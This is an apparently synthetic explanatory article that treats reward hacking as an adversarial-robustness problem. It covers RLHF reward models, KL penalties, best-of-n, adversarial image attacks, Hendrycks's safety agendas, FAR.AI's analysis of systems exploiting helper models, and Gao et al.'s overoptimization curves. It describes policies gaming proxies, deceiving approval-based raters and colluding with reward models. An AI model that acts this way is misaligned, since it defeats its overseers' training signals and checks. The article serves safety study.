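# Proxy gaming as a problem of adversarial robustness

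## What are proxies, reward models and adversarial examples?

Proxy gaming happens when a system optimized for a measurable stand-in for a goal raises its score in ways that do not advance the goal. Machine learning researchers also call it reward hacking. The problem is older than computers, but it took a particular form in AI once developers began training models against scores produced by other neural networks, because those networks make mistakes of their own. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) likened these mistakes to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool image classifiers. The comparison connects two lines of research that developed mostly separately, one on teaching machines goals from human judgements and one on the reliability of image recognition.

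### The boat race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes an agent trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. CoastRunners players earn points by hitting targets along the route, not by progressing around the course, but the researchers assumed that a high score would go with finishing the race. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing each pass to when they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

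The intent here, what the people setting the task wanted, was for the boat to finish quickly and ahead of the others. The proxy, the measurable quantity they chose to optimize, was the game's score. Circling in the lagoon was proxy gaming because it raised the score without getting the boat closer to the finish.

DeepMind (2020) pointed out that the reward for hitting targets had changed the optimal policy, where a policy is the agent's rule for choosing what to do. The lagoon was the best place on the map to score points, so the agent's behaviour wasn't a sign of poor learning, and a stronger learning algorithm would presumably have found the lagoon sooner. The score may well have been a decent measure of racing skill among people who were trying to race, but it stopped being one when an agent began to search for points. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that "when a measure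 becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," which is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in 1975.

### Learning a score from comparisons

CoastRunners has a built-in score, but nobody has a formula for scoring a helpful answer or a good backflip. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted a simulated robot to learn to do a backflip, among other tasks. People can recognize a good backflip, but they can't grade every attempt, because reinforcement learning needs hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Christiano and colleagues therefore trained a second neural network, called a reward model, to predict people's judgments and grade the attempts in their place.

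The raters did not give marks. They watched two clips, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, who applied the method to text, had found in early trials that people struggle to give consistent fine-grained numbers, and that comparisons were almost as useful. The raw material is then a pile of choices, and something has to turn choices into scores. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It gives each option a score $r$ and sets the probability that a rater prefers A to B at

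$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

The right-hand expression is the logistic function of the difference between the scores. Suppose answer A has a score of 2 and answer B a score of 1. The difference is 1, and $1/(1+e^{-1})$ is about 0.73, so the model predicts that raters will choose A about 73% of the time. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same prediction, since only the difference matters. A difference of 3 gives 95%, and a difference of zero gives an even split. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings is an estimate of how often one will beat the other.

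Training fits the network's scores to the raters' choices. The formula converts the scores into predicted probabilities, and the penalty for each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the option the rater chose. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the penalty is 0.31 when the rater picks A and 1.31 when the rater picks B. The training algorithm adjusts the network's weights to reduce the total penalty over thousands of comparisons. Christiano and colleagues allowed for human error by assuming that raters answer at random 10% of the time. This lowers the predicted probability of A from 73% to about 71% and keeps any prediction from going above 95%, however large the gap in scores.

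InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 language model, is the best-documented early example of a general-purpose assistant trained with a reward model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), by Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, reports that the labelers who compared answers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. In a separate test, reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labelers who had supplied their training data, and 69.6% of the choices made by other labelers. A reward model therefore predicted a labeler's choice nearly as well as another labeler would have. But these figures are averages over answers that language models ordinarily write, so they don't show how a reward model scores an answer unlike anything in its training data.

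A reward model is also a proxy for another proxy, because it approximates the raters' choices, which approximate the intent. Ouyang and colleagues noted that their labelers were not the users who had written the prompts, and could be wrong about what those users meant.

### Training against the score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, puts the reward model to work. InstructGPT's version had three steps:

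1. Contractors wrote good answers to sample prompts, and the developers trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. The result was the starting policy. For a language model, the policy is its rule for choosing what text to produce.
2. Contractors ranked several model answers to the same prompt, between four and nine at a time, and the developers fitted a reward model to the rankings. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons. This step used about 33,000 prompts.
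3. The policy answered another 31,000 prompts. The reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) changed the policy's weights so that high-scoring answers became more likely.

The third step involves no human labels. In the summarization experiments of Ziegler and colleagues, people supplied at most 60,000 labels, while the policy trained on 2 million scored attempts, so nearly all of its feedback came from the reward model. Developers can return to the second step, collect comparisons of the new policy's answers and refit the reward model. Ziegler and colleagues did this throughout the summarization training. Otherwise, a reward model fitted to the starting policy's text would have had to score the trained policy's rather different text.

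Most versions of the loop also charge the policy for moving away from where it started. In place of the bare score $r(x,y)$ for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, the policy maximizes

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)},$$

where $\pi$ gives the probability of the answer under the policy in training, $\rho$ gives its probability under the starting policy, and $\beta$ sets the price. If training has raised the probability of some answer from 2% to 20%, the ratio is 10 and its natural logarithm is about 2.3. At $\beta = 0.1$, which Ziegler and colleagues used for news summaries, the answer loses 0.23 points. The average of the logarithm over the answers that the trained policy gives is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, between the two policies. It is zero when they are identical and grows as they part, and its unit, with natural logarithms, is the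 nat.

Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty to preserve some variety in the output and to keep the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are meaningful. In their style experiments, they also relied on it to keep passages coherent, because raters judged only whether a passage was cheerful or vivid. The formula is still standard. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents the same objective because a policy that maximizes the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors.

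How strong is the restraint? The policy that best trades score against penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to $\rho(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. At $\beta = 0.1$, one extra point of score multiplies an answer's weight by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. An answer that the starting policy would produce a million times less often than some rival becomes equally likely once its score is 1.4 points higher. And a point is not a large amount here, because Ziegler and colleagues scaled their reward model so that one point was one standard deviation of the scores of ordinary outputs. The penalty makes strange answers expensive, but a high enough score will still pay for them. (This is the theoretical optimum; real training runs often stop short of it.)

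There is a simpler way to optimize against a reward model, which leaves the policy's weights alone. In best-of-*n* sampling the policy writes *n* answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used it alongside reinforcement learning to measure how true quality eventually falls while the proxy score keeps climbing. One attraction for such work is that the KL divergence follows from *n* by a formula:

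$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

Picking the better of two answers gives a divergence of about 0.19 nats from the starting policy. Picking the best of 16 gives about 1.8 nats, and the best of 1,000 gives roughly 6. Gao and colleagues went up to 60,000 answers per prompt, which gives only about 10. Because the divergence grows with the logarithm of *n*, best-of-*n* stays close to the starting policy unless *n* is enormous. Reinforcement learning has no such built-in limit and can move much further from the starting policy, since every update begins from the policy that the last one produced.

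### Adversarial examples

The term "adversarial example" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which used it for images altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel them. The researchers took an image that a network classified correctly, chose a wrong label, and searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would make the network output that label. The search succeeded for every network and every image they tried. In one test, they altered a random selection of photographs so that AlexNet, a leading classifier of the time, labelled them as ostriches. The average change was about 0.0065 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, too little for a person to notice.

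In the same paper, Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to images of handwritten digits until people could hardly read them, and a classifier still got 51% of them right. When they used their search to alter the digits instead, the changes were far smaller, but the classifiers that the search had targeted got none right. Such images lie in small regions of the space of possible images, which random sampling will almost never hit but an optimizer can find directly.

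Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, made the search cheap. A network's gradient with respect to its input gives, for each pixel, the direction in which a small change would increase the error. Their fast gradient sign method moves every pixel by the same tiny amount $\epsilon$ in its own worst direction:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big),$$

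where $J$ is the network's error on image $x$ with correct label $y$ and weights $\theta$. In their best-known picture, which the survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprints, this turns a "panda" into a "gibbon". Their explanation was that networks behave in a nearly linear way, so that small pushes add up. If an image has 150,000 pixel values, each push is 0.007 and the average weight has a size of 0.01 (the last figure is invented for the sum), the total shift in a linear unit is 10.5, although no single pixel has visibly changed.

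Both methods look for an input that maximizes error within an allowed set. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this down in the form that later work took over:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The inner maximization is the attack. The attacker picks the change $\delta$ with the greatest loss $L$ from $S$, the set of allowed changes, which might be all those that move no pixel by more than $\epsilon$. Adversarial robustness means that this worst-case loss stays small, so it is defined relative to a particular $S$. A network can be robust to tiny pixel changes but fail on rotated pictures. The outer minimization is adversarial training. Developers search for inputs that fool the current network, train it on them with the correct labels, and search again because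 the old attacks become less effective as the weights change.

Goodfellow and colleagues had already tried adversarial training on handwritten digits. It cut their network's error rate on images produced by the fast gradient sign method from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size hardly helped, leaving error rates of 86% and 90% in two versions. Mądry and colleagues trained with a stronger, many-step attack and reached 89% accuracy on digits under the worst attacks they tried, but only 46% on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs. Research on the weakness has continued, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still defines an adversarial example much as Szegedy and colleagues did.

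Adversarial training needs a correct label for every input that the search finds. For images, people don't have to supply these labels. Goodfellow and colleagues describe the procedure as asking for labels on new points, with the human labeler replaced by a simple rule that copies the label of the nearest original image. The rule is safe because changing every pixel in a picture of a panda by an invisible amount still leaves a picture of a panda.

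## What did the machine learning safety agenda claim?

The idea that a learned reward might have adversarial examples is older than the 2021 agenda. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) raised it in a chapter on reward hacking, which it illustrated with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. If the designers reward the robot for seeing no messes, it may close its eyes. If they reward it for every mess it cleans up, it may make more messes. If they notice that good cleaning uses a lot of bleach and reward the robot for using it, the robot may pour bleach down the drain.

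Amodei and colleagues listed six ways such failures can arise. One of them, which they called abstract rewards, concerns learned rewards. The robot's designers would probably need a neural network to recognize an abstract concept such as whether an office is clean. Neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples, so a reward that depends on one is vulnerable too. In a high-dimensional space, an agent may be able to exploit a reward that is pathologically high along just one dimension.

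They also sketched ten remedies. Under "adversarial reward functions", they wrote that a learning system has, in some sense, "an adversarial relationship with its reward function", because it benefits from any flaw that yields reward, regardless of what the designers intended. The system may be a powerful agent, while the reward function is fixed and cannot respond. They suggested making the reward function an agent too, which would look for situations that the system rates highly and a person rates poorly. This agent would have to be more powerful than the system it checks, "in a somewhat subtle sense" that they did not specify.

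Adversarial training was a separate and more modest proposal among the ten partial remedies that Amodei and colleagues listed in 2016, and it dealt mainly with one of the six causes of reward hacking. They recommended it for the learned parts of a reward, but warned that it could solve only part of the problem because adversarial examples are only one form of reward hacking. It wouldn't help with the robot that closes its eyes, for example, because a perfectly robust vision network would correctly find no mess in a black camera image. The designers' mistake was to reward what the robot sees instead of the state of the office.

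### The 2021 agenda

John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, who co-wrote that paper, later wrote *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* with Dan Hendrycks and Nicholas Carlini. The later paper divides safety research into four areas. Robustness means withstanding attacks and rare events, and monitoring means detecting hazards. Alignment means building models that represent human values and optimize them safely. Systemic safety deals with a model's surroundings, such as the security of the software around it. The paper places proxy gaming under alignment, although its two remedies for the problem come from robustness and monitoring.

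Their alignment chapter describes four technical difficulties with objectives:

- Objectives can be hard to specify. Developers can easily measure clicks and watch time, but wellbeing, good judgement and autonomy are hard even to define. Research on value learning would train models to approximate such values.
- Objectives can be hard to optimize. Short-term and long-term wellbeing often pull in opposite directions, for instance, and a system that breaks a goal into subgoals may end up pursuing the subgoals instead.
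- Proxies for objectives can be brittle. A proxy that works well at first may fail once something optimizes it hard, or once circumstances change.
- Proxies can have consequences that nobody intended, neither the people who set them nor the agent that optimizes them. Some platforms maximized clicks as an approximation to enjoyment, and ended up addicting many of their users.

Hendrycks and colleagues made the claim about robustness only when discussing brittleness. They did not present robustness as a solution to alignment as a whole, and they did not suggest that a robust reward model would settle how to measure wellbeing or stop a system from pursuing its subgoals.

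Hendrycks and colleagues considered a neural network that defines a utility function, which scores outcomes by how good they are, and a second network trained to maximize that score. They argued that training would reward the second network for finding and exploiting any errors in the utility function, much as an attacker does with adversarial examples. They concluded that researchers should try to make learned reward functions adversarially robust, and should regularly test them for loopholes.

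The agenda used "adversarially robust" in a broader sense than most researchers who worked on images did. Elsewhere, it urged the field not to focus too heavily on tiny pixel changes. Malicious software can evade a detector without looking almost identical to a harmless program, and someone who wants to evade a copyright filter can rotate the picture. A policy trained against a reward model has the same freedom, because it can output any text. But the agenda also conceded that defences were struggling to keep up with attacks, so it was recommending something that nobody yet knew how to build.

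Operators can monitor the system that optimizes a proxy without changing the proxy itself. Hendrycks and colleagues applied this idea to proxies based on human approval, which a model can satisfy by deceiving people. Anomaly detectors, which flag unusual inputs or behaviour, could help operators notice deception and decide when to stop an agent. Research on honesty could make models less likely to deceive, and future systems might check claims that people have no time to verify. These measures could help even if the reward model still had exploitable errors.

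Brittleness also has a cause that has nothing to do with optimization, and for this reason the agenda pairs proxy gaming with "value clarification". Values change as people confront new questions, such as whether to infect volunteers for science or how to distribute vaccines fairly, and a proxy from before the change will be out of date. Hendrycks and colleagues proposed building AI systems that can reason about ethics at an expert level and find flaws in proxies that people have put into words. (Whether this would help with raters who misjudge the answers in front of them is a separate question.)

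Hendrycks was more direct in a commentary for the Alignment Newsletter. He explained that the paper left existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent catastrophe) mostly implicit to avoid alienating academic readers, and then said how each of the paper's problems related to that risk. For proxy gaming he wrote only "Obvious", and for adversarial robustness he wrote that it is "needed for proxy gaming".

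### The stronger claim of 2022

*Open Problems in AI X-Risk* (2022), a post that Hendrycks co-wrote for readers already interested in existential risk, goes beyond saying that robustness is needed and comes much closer to saying that it is enough. It repeats the scenario in which one AI encodes a proxy for human values and another optimizes it. It then claims that if gaming becomes difficult enough, the optimizer "can be impelled to optimize the objective correctly", and that a hypothetical human value function that is fully adversarially robust "should be safe to optimize". *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) makes both claims in the same words and adds that attacks might be large, unforeseen and visible, and that there might be no person around to notice them.

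A short calculation makes the claim about safety more exact. Let $v(x)$ be the true value of an output $x$ and $r(x)$ its proxy score, and suppose that the two never differ by more than $\epsilon$ on any output the optimizer could produce. Write $\hat{x}$ for the output with the highest score and $x^*$ for the output with the highest true value. Then

$$v(\hat{x}) \;\ge\; r(\hat{x}) - \epsilon \;\ge\; r(x^*) - \epsilon \;\ge\; v(x^*) - 2\epsilon.$$

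The first and last steps use the limit on the error, and the middle step holds because no output scores higher than $\hat{x}$. If the error is never more than half a point, the highest-scoring output is at most one point worse than the best one available, however hard the optimizer searches.

This only works if the limit holds for every output the optimizer can reach, which can't be established from average accuracy figures like InstructGPT's. A single output that scores 50 points too high breaks the guarantee, and a strong optimizer may well find it.

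The claim that the optimizer "can be impelled" to do the right thing is less precise, and seems to depend on whether it is easier to raise the score by writing a better answer or by finding a flaw in the proxy. As long as writing a better answer is easier, training will mostly produce better answers. But this can change during training, because the easy improvements run out and the flaws remain. A proxy could therefore be robust enough for a short training run but fail in a longer one.

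If $v$ stands for what raters would say, a robust reward model will reproduce the raters' mistakes, and an optimizer will pursue those too. Calling $v$ a "human value function" assumes that someone has already dealt with this problem. Hendrycks and Mazeika discussed the danger under a separate heading, "proxy misspecification", and warned that a sufficiently powerful AI might successfully optimize a flawed objective to an extreme degree.

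The 2022 post also records four criticisms of research on adversarial robustness, not all of which its authors accepted:

- Most researchers study particular kinds of changes to images and neglect more important things, such as unforeseen attacks and large distortions.
- Little of what they learn about images seems to carry over to text, and images may matter less to advanced AI than text does.
- Robustness is expensive. Adversarial training dramatically reduced accuracy on ordinary images, and developers might not want to pay that price.
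- Two intelligent systems may collude. If the reward model cooperates with the policy, it doesn't matter how hard it is to fool.

The post's partial answer to the complaints about images is that attacks that follow a network's gradient are extremely strong on images and weaker on text, so researchers can learn more from images about how to withstand a powerful optimizer. Only the criticism about collusion casts doubt on whether a robust proxy would help. The others are about whether anyone can build one, or whether the field is working on the right version of the problem.

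Another common objection is that models will become robust by themselves as they become more capable. The post disagreed, claiming that general progress barely helps. *Safetywashing* (2024), a study of whether safety benchmarks measure safety progress, lists this objection among arguments for and against robustness research that it considers unhelpful. It compared benchmark scores with general capability and found different results for older tests of adversarial robustness than for tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. People had made similar verbal arguments about both. A trend in one kind of robustness, in either direction, may therefore not hold for reward models.

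### The argument, premise by premise

Put together, the 2021 and 2022 versions rest on seven premises:

1. Developers will train capable systems against scores from learned proxies. (Empirical.)
2. Learned proxies contain errors, and some of these errors give high scores to outputs that people would reject. (Empirical.)
3. Optimization finds such errors often enough to do harm. (Empirical, and the answer depends on how strong the optimizer is.)
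4. The errors are similar enough to adversarial examples for the same defences to work on them. (Partly a question of definition and partly empirical.)
5. Researchers can make a proxy robust against anything that a strong optimizer might produce, at a cost that developers will accept. (Empirical.)
6. If no output can score much higher than it deserves, then an optimizer can reach a very high score only by doing what the proxy stands for. (Not empirical. It follows from the calculation above.)
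7. What the proxy stands for is what people actually want. (Partly empirical and partly ethical.)

The 2021 recommendation to seek robust reward functions and test them for loopholes depends only on premises 1 to 4. It would be good advice even if full robustness were unattainable, since a proxy with fewer flaws is presumably better than one with more. The 2022 statement about a fully robust value function is hypothetical and depends only on premises 6 and 7, but unless premise 5 is also true, it describes a proxy that nobody can obtain.

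Premise 1 was already true of InstructGPT, and the next two have a good deal of support. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) gives many examples of reward hacking and predicts that training a model on a proxy for people's preferences will often encourage it to exploit the proxy's weaknesses. Premise 5 was the weakest when Hendrycks and his co-authors wrote. According to the 2022 post, no model had human-level robustness even on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits that is one of the simplest in machine learning.

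### Alignment, monitoring or robustness?

Hendrycks has classified proxy gaming differently over the years. The 2021 agenda places it under alignment. His 2022 course on machine learning safety covered how to detect it in the monitoring unit, though the robustness unit also mentioned reward models that collapse under optimization pressure. In February 2023, Hendrycks placed it under robustness in *Surveying Safety Research Directions*, a talk to other researchers. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) treats it as one way people might lose control of "rogue AIs", and Hendrycks's later textbook places it under robustness again.

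The moves seem to have happened more because proxy gaming doesn't fit the categories than because anyone changed their mind. It is a failure of objectives, which makes it an alignment problem, but its remedies come from robustness and monitoring.

In the talk, however, Hendrycks made a milder claim, close to the 2021 version, though he didn't take back the stronger one. He called the policy "functionally adversarial" to the proxy and said that a more robust proxy would lead to fewer undesirable behaviours, but he didn't suggest that a proxy could become safe to optimize. He also said that he was suspicious of any single solution to the alignment problem. He brought up proxy gaming again when he discussed monitoring, because gaming often involves unusual behaviour, which an anomaly detector might catch early enough for the model to fall back on a more cautious policy.

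Hendrycks's textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2025), is even more cautious. It distinguishes three kinds of defect in proxies. Structural errors leave out things that people care about, as when YouTube judged videos by watch time and ended up promoting inflammatory ones. Limits to supervision arise because evaluators have too little time or too few sensors, or because the network used in their place is too small. A proxy may also lack adaptivity, so that it becomes less suitable as people or machines learn to game it. Better adversarial training might make a network harder to fool, but it can't add the values that watch time leaves out.

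Hendrycks says that models may one day become good at representing a wider set of human values, and that how well proxies work will then depend largely on their resistance to adversarial attack. On this view, robustness becomes the main problem only after much progress on specification. He adds that perfecting proxies may be impossible and that the history of adversarial examples suggests attackers have the advantage. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* also doubts premise 7, on the grounds that philosophers have been trying to describe human values precisely for millennia and a flawless description is out of reach.

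### From reward models to helpers in general

In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), researchers at FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, extended the argument beyond reward models. They distinguished the main system, which is the AI that developers ultimately want to use, from helpers, which are models that help train or check it. Helpers include reward models and tools that search the main system's network for signs of hidden goals. Most plans for aligning advanced AI rely on helpers, and the researchers argued that these plans will fail if the main system exploits its helpers.

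How likely the main system is to exploit the helper depends on its ability and incentive to do so. The incentive is strongest when training directly rewards the main system for fooling the helper. The researchers rated five approaches and described the ratings as subjective.

| Approach | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive to exploit it | Overall risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
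| Scalable oversight (AI helps people judge work that they could not judge alone) | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation learning (the system copies demonstrations) | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitative iterated distillation and amplification (a system that learned by imitation improves by consulting copies of itself) | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools (adversarial tests and methods for inspecting a network) | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

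Reward models and scalable oversight get the worst ratings because the helper's verdict is the training signal. In imitation learning, the system only has to match what people did, so it gains little from fooling anyone, but it also can't get much better than the people it copies. A system that consults copies of itself is well placed to exploit their weaknesses because it shares them, but it does better by avoiding questions that its copies are likely to get wrong. If one copy does go wrong, the error can spread to the others. Auditing tools provide no training signal, but they still influence training indirectly. When a system fails an audit, its developers will probably adjust the training and try again, and after enough attempts they may get a system that passes without being any safer.

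The ratings depend on the assumption that helpers can be exploited. The FAR.AI researchers knew of no machine learning system for a non-trivial task that had ever withstood a well-resourced attack. They had trained an adversary against KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Training the adversary took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and the adversary won 97% of its games against a superhuman version of the program. They had chosen Go because they expected Go programs, which are built to withstand opponents, to be hard to exploit. DensePure, one of the best defences for image classifiers at the time, could guarantee the right label for only 54.6% of test photographs under one type of invisible change, less than the 62% of unaltered photographs that AlexNet labelled correctly in 2012.

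In March 2023 the researchers also estimated when, if ever, someone would solve adversarial robustness. They counted the problem as solved if nobody could in practice exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe, even if smaller errors remained. They gave the example of a reward model for a self-driving car that gives 1 point for arriving, subtracts 10 for a crash, and wrongly gives 3 for circling the block when certain stickers are on the road signs. An attacker could use the stickers to delay the passengers, but not to kill them.

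Even by this standard, the researchers gave only a 20% chance of a solution before transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to transform society. They gave a 45% chance of a solution afterwards and a 35% chance of none at all. A solution in time would take a new insight or steady progress, and nearly a decade of research had brought little progress. After transformative AI arrives, far more money will depend on robustness, and AI systems can do some of the research. But attacks may keep improving as fast as defences. The researchers also pointed out that human intelligence does not guarantee robustness, citing cult members who gave up their possessions and sometimes their lives.

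A solution that comes after the first transformative systems is too late for anyone who hopes to use a reward model to help align them. On these figures, the chance of that or worse was 80%. The researchers also thought that people who expected transformative AI soon should be more pessimistic about finding a solution in time, and AI has advanced very quickly since 2023. The researchers preferred to look for alignment methods that still work when the helper models have exploitable flaws.

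## What happens when a policy is optimized hard against a reward model?

The obvious way to measure whether optimization finds a reward model's errors often enough to do harm is to optimize a policy against the reward model, stop at many points, and ask people to judge a large number of answers each time. This is expensive, so although developers had often seen quality fall late in training, nobody had measured the fall carefully before Gao and colleagues did in 2022.

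They replaced the people with a reward model that OpenAI had trained for InstructGPT, and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer it scored higher as the better one. They held back a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, by best-of-*n* sampling or by reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model. Because gold scores needed no human labelling, they could track the policy's quality throughout optimization.

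The gold model and the proxies share an architecture, so they may make the same mistakes, which would make the proxies look better than they are. The experiment also can't detect cases in which the labels themselves don't reflect what people intend.

One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, a proxy with 12 million parameters scored "A sponge" highest. Among 100, it scored a description of a tornado highest, at 0.90 against 0.23 for the sponge. The gold model gave the tornado −0.34 and the sponge 0.48. Among 30,000 answers, the proxy scored a pothole highest, and the gold model gave that answer 0.55, slightly more than the correct one. Results for single prompts are erratic like this, and the gold model seems to score riddles poorly. The pattern only becomes clear in averages over many prompts.

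### Two curves

On average, the gold reward rises at first, reaches a peak and then falls, while the proxy score keeps climbing. Gao and colleagues plotted the gold reward against $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. They set the starting policy's average reward to zero and scaled the gold scores to have a standard deviation of 1. For best-of-*n* the curve follows

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d),$$

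and for reinforcement learning it follows

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

In both formulas, $\alpha$ determines the early gains and $\beta$ determines how strongly the curve bends downwards. Their values differ between the two methods and from one proxy to another. The formulas are fitted to data rather than derived from theory, and the one for reinforcement learning probably fails near $d = 0$, where its slope is infinite. But the researchers chose the best-of-*n* formula after seeing results only up to *n* = 1,000, and it predicted the gold reward well up to *n* = 60,000.

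The following numbers are invented to show how the best-of-*n* formula behaves when $\alpha$ is 1.

| $d$ | KL divergence (nats) | Answers per prompt (*n*) | Gold reward if $\beta = 0.25$ | Gold reward if $\beta = 0.125$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | about 6 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 4 | about 147 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 9 | about 22,000 | 0.75 | 1.88 |
| 4 | 16 | about 24 million | 0.00 | 2.00 |

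With $\beta$ at 0.25, the gold reward peaks at 1 when $d = 2$ and falls back to zero at $d = 4$. A developer who picks the best of 22,000 answers does no better than one who picks the best of 6, despite generating thousands of times as many answers. In general, the peak is at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and has a height of $\alpha^2/4\beta$. Halving $\beta$ therefore doubles the peak's height and moves it from 147 answers per prompt to about 24 million, which is more than anyone is likely to generate.

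The peak for reinforcement learning is more sensitive to $\beta$. It lies where $\log d = \alpha/\beta - 1$, and its height is $\beta e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. If $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.5 (again invented numbers), the gold reward peaks at about 1.4, after 7 nats. Halving $\beta$ raises the peak to 5.0 and moves it to about 400 nats. The formula should not be trusted that far out, but it suggests that a modest improvement in the proxy could allow much more training.

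Reinforcement learning needs far more KL divergence than best-of-*n* to produce the same improvement or the same damage. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) calculated the largest gain in score that any method could achieve at a given divergence. In their tests on summarization and safety, best-of-*n* came close to this limit throughout, while PPO and GRPO, a newer reinforcement learning algorithm, fell well short. A policy can change in many ways that don't affect its score, and all of them add to the divergence. KL divergence measures how far a policy has moved, so it is an imperfect measure of how hard the policy has been optimized. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy score instead of KL divergence, reinforcement learning and best-of-*n* looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a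 somewhat higher peak.

### What moves the peak?

Larger reward models were harder to overoptimize. $\beta$ fell smoothly and roughly logarithmically as the number of parameters grew. In the reinforcement learning runs, a single value of $\alpha$ fitted every proxy, so a larger reward model helped only by lowering $\beta$. For best-of-*n*, $\alpha$ changed with size too.

More data also helped, though less predictably. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did barely better than chance. Guessing gives an average penalty of 0.693 per comparison, and proxies trained on 2,000 comparisons scored 0.686. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons lowered this only to 0.684, while training on 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655. Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that two reward models with the same error on held-out comparisons will withstand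 optimization equally well, regardless of their size or amount of training data.

The size of the policy had little effect on how soon or how much it overoptimized the proxy. A 6-billion-parameter policy started from better answers than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimization, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. This is surprising, because one would expect a more capable policy to find a proxy's flaws sooner.

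This comparison involved only two policies, and other evidence is mixed. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites a finding that a model with 6.9 billion parameters overoptimized less than one with 1 billion under direct alignment algorithms, which train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. It also cites work in which more capable agents often exploited faulty rewards more, earning higher proxy scores and lower true ones. The 2022 result is therefore weak grounds for assuming that a proxy that is safe with today's policy will be safe with a stronger one.

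### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguished four ways in which optimization can break the link between a proxy and a goal: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Gao and colleagues used these categories to interpret their curves, in which the gold reward falls instead of levelling off.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Tall people tend to be better at basketball, but the link is loose, so the tallest candidates will usually be less good than their height suggests. In the simplest case, the proxy score is the gold reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed around zero. An output with a proxy score of $s$ then has an expected gold reward of

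$$s \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}.$$

If the noise varies as much as the gold reward does, every extra point of proxy score brings half a point of real improvement. The gold reward still rises whenever the proxy score does, so noise of this kind can't explain a gold reward curve that turns down.

Extremal Goodhart happens when optimization pushes outputs into a range where relationships learned from the training data no longer hold. Suppose the longer answer was always better in the training comparisons. The proxy learns to reward length, and gives its highest scores to answers much longer than any in its training data, where extra length no longer helps. Gao and colleagues had seen this problem in other experiments with the InstructGPT set-up, where optimized policies wrote very long answers when a short one would have been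 better.

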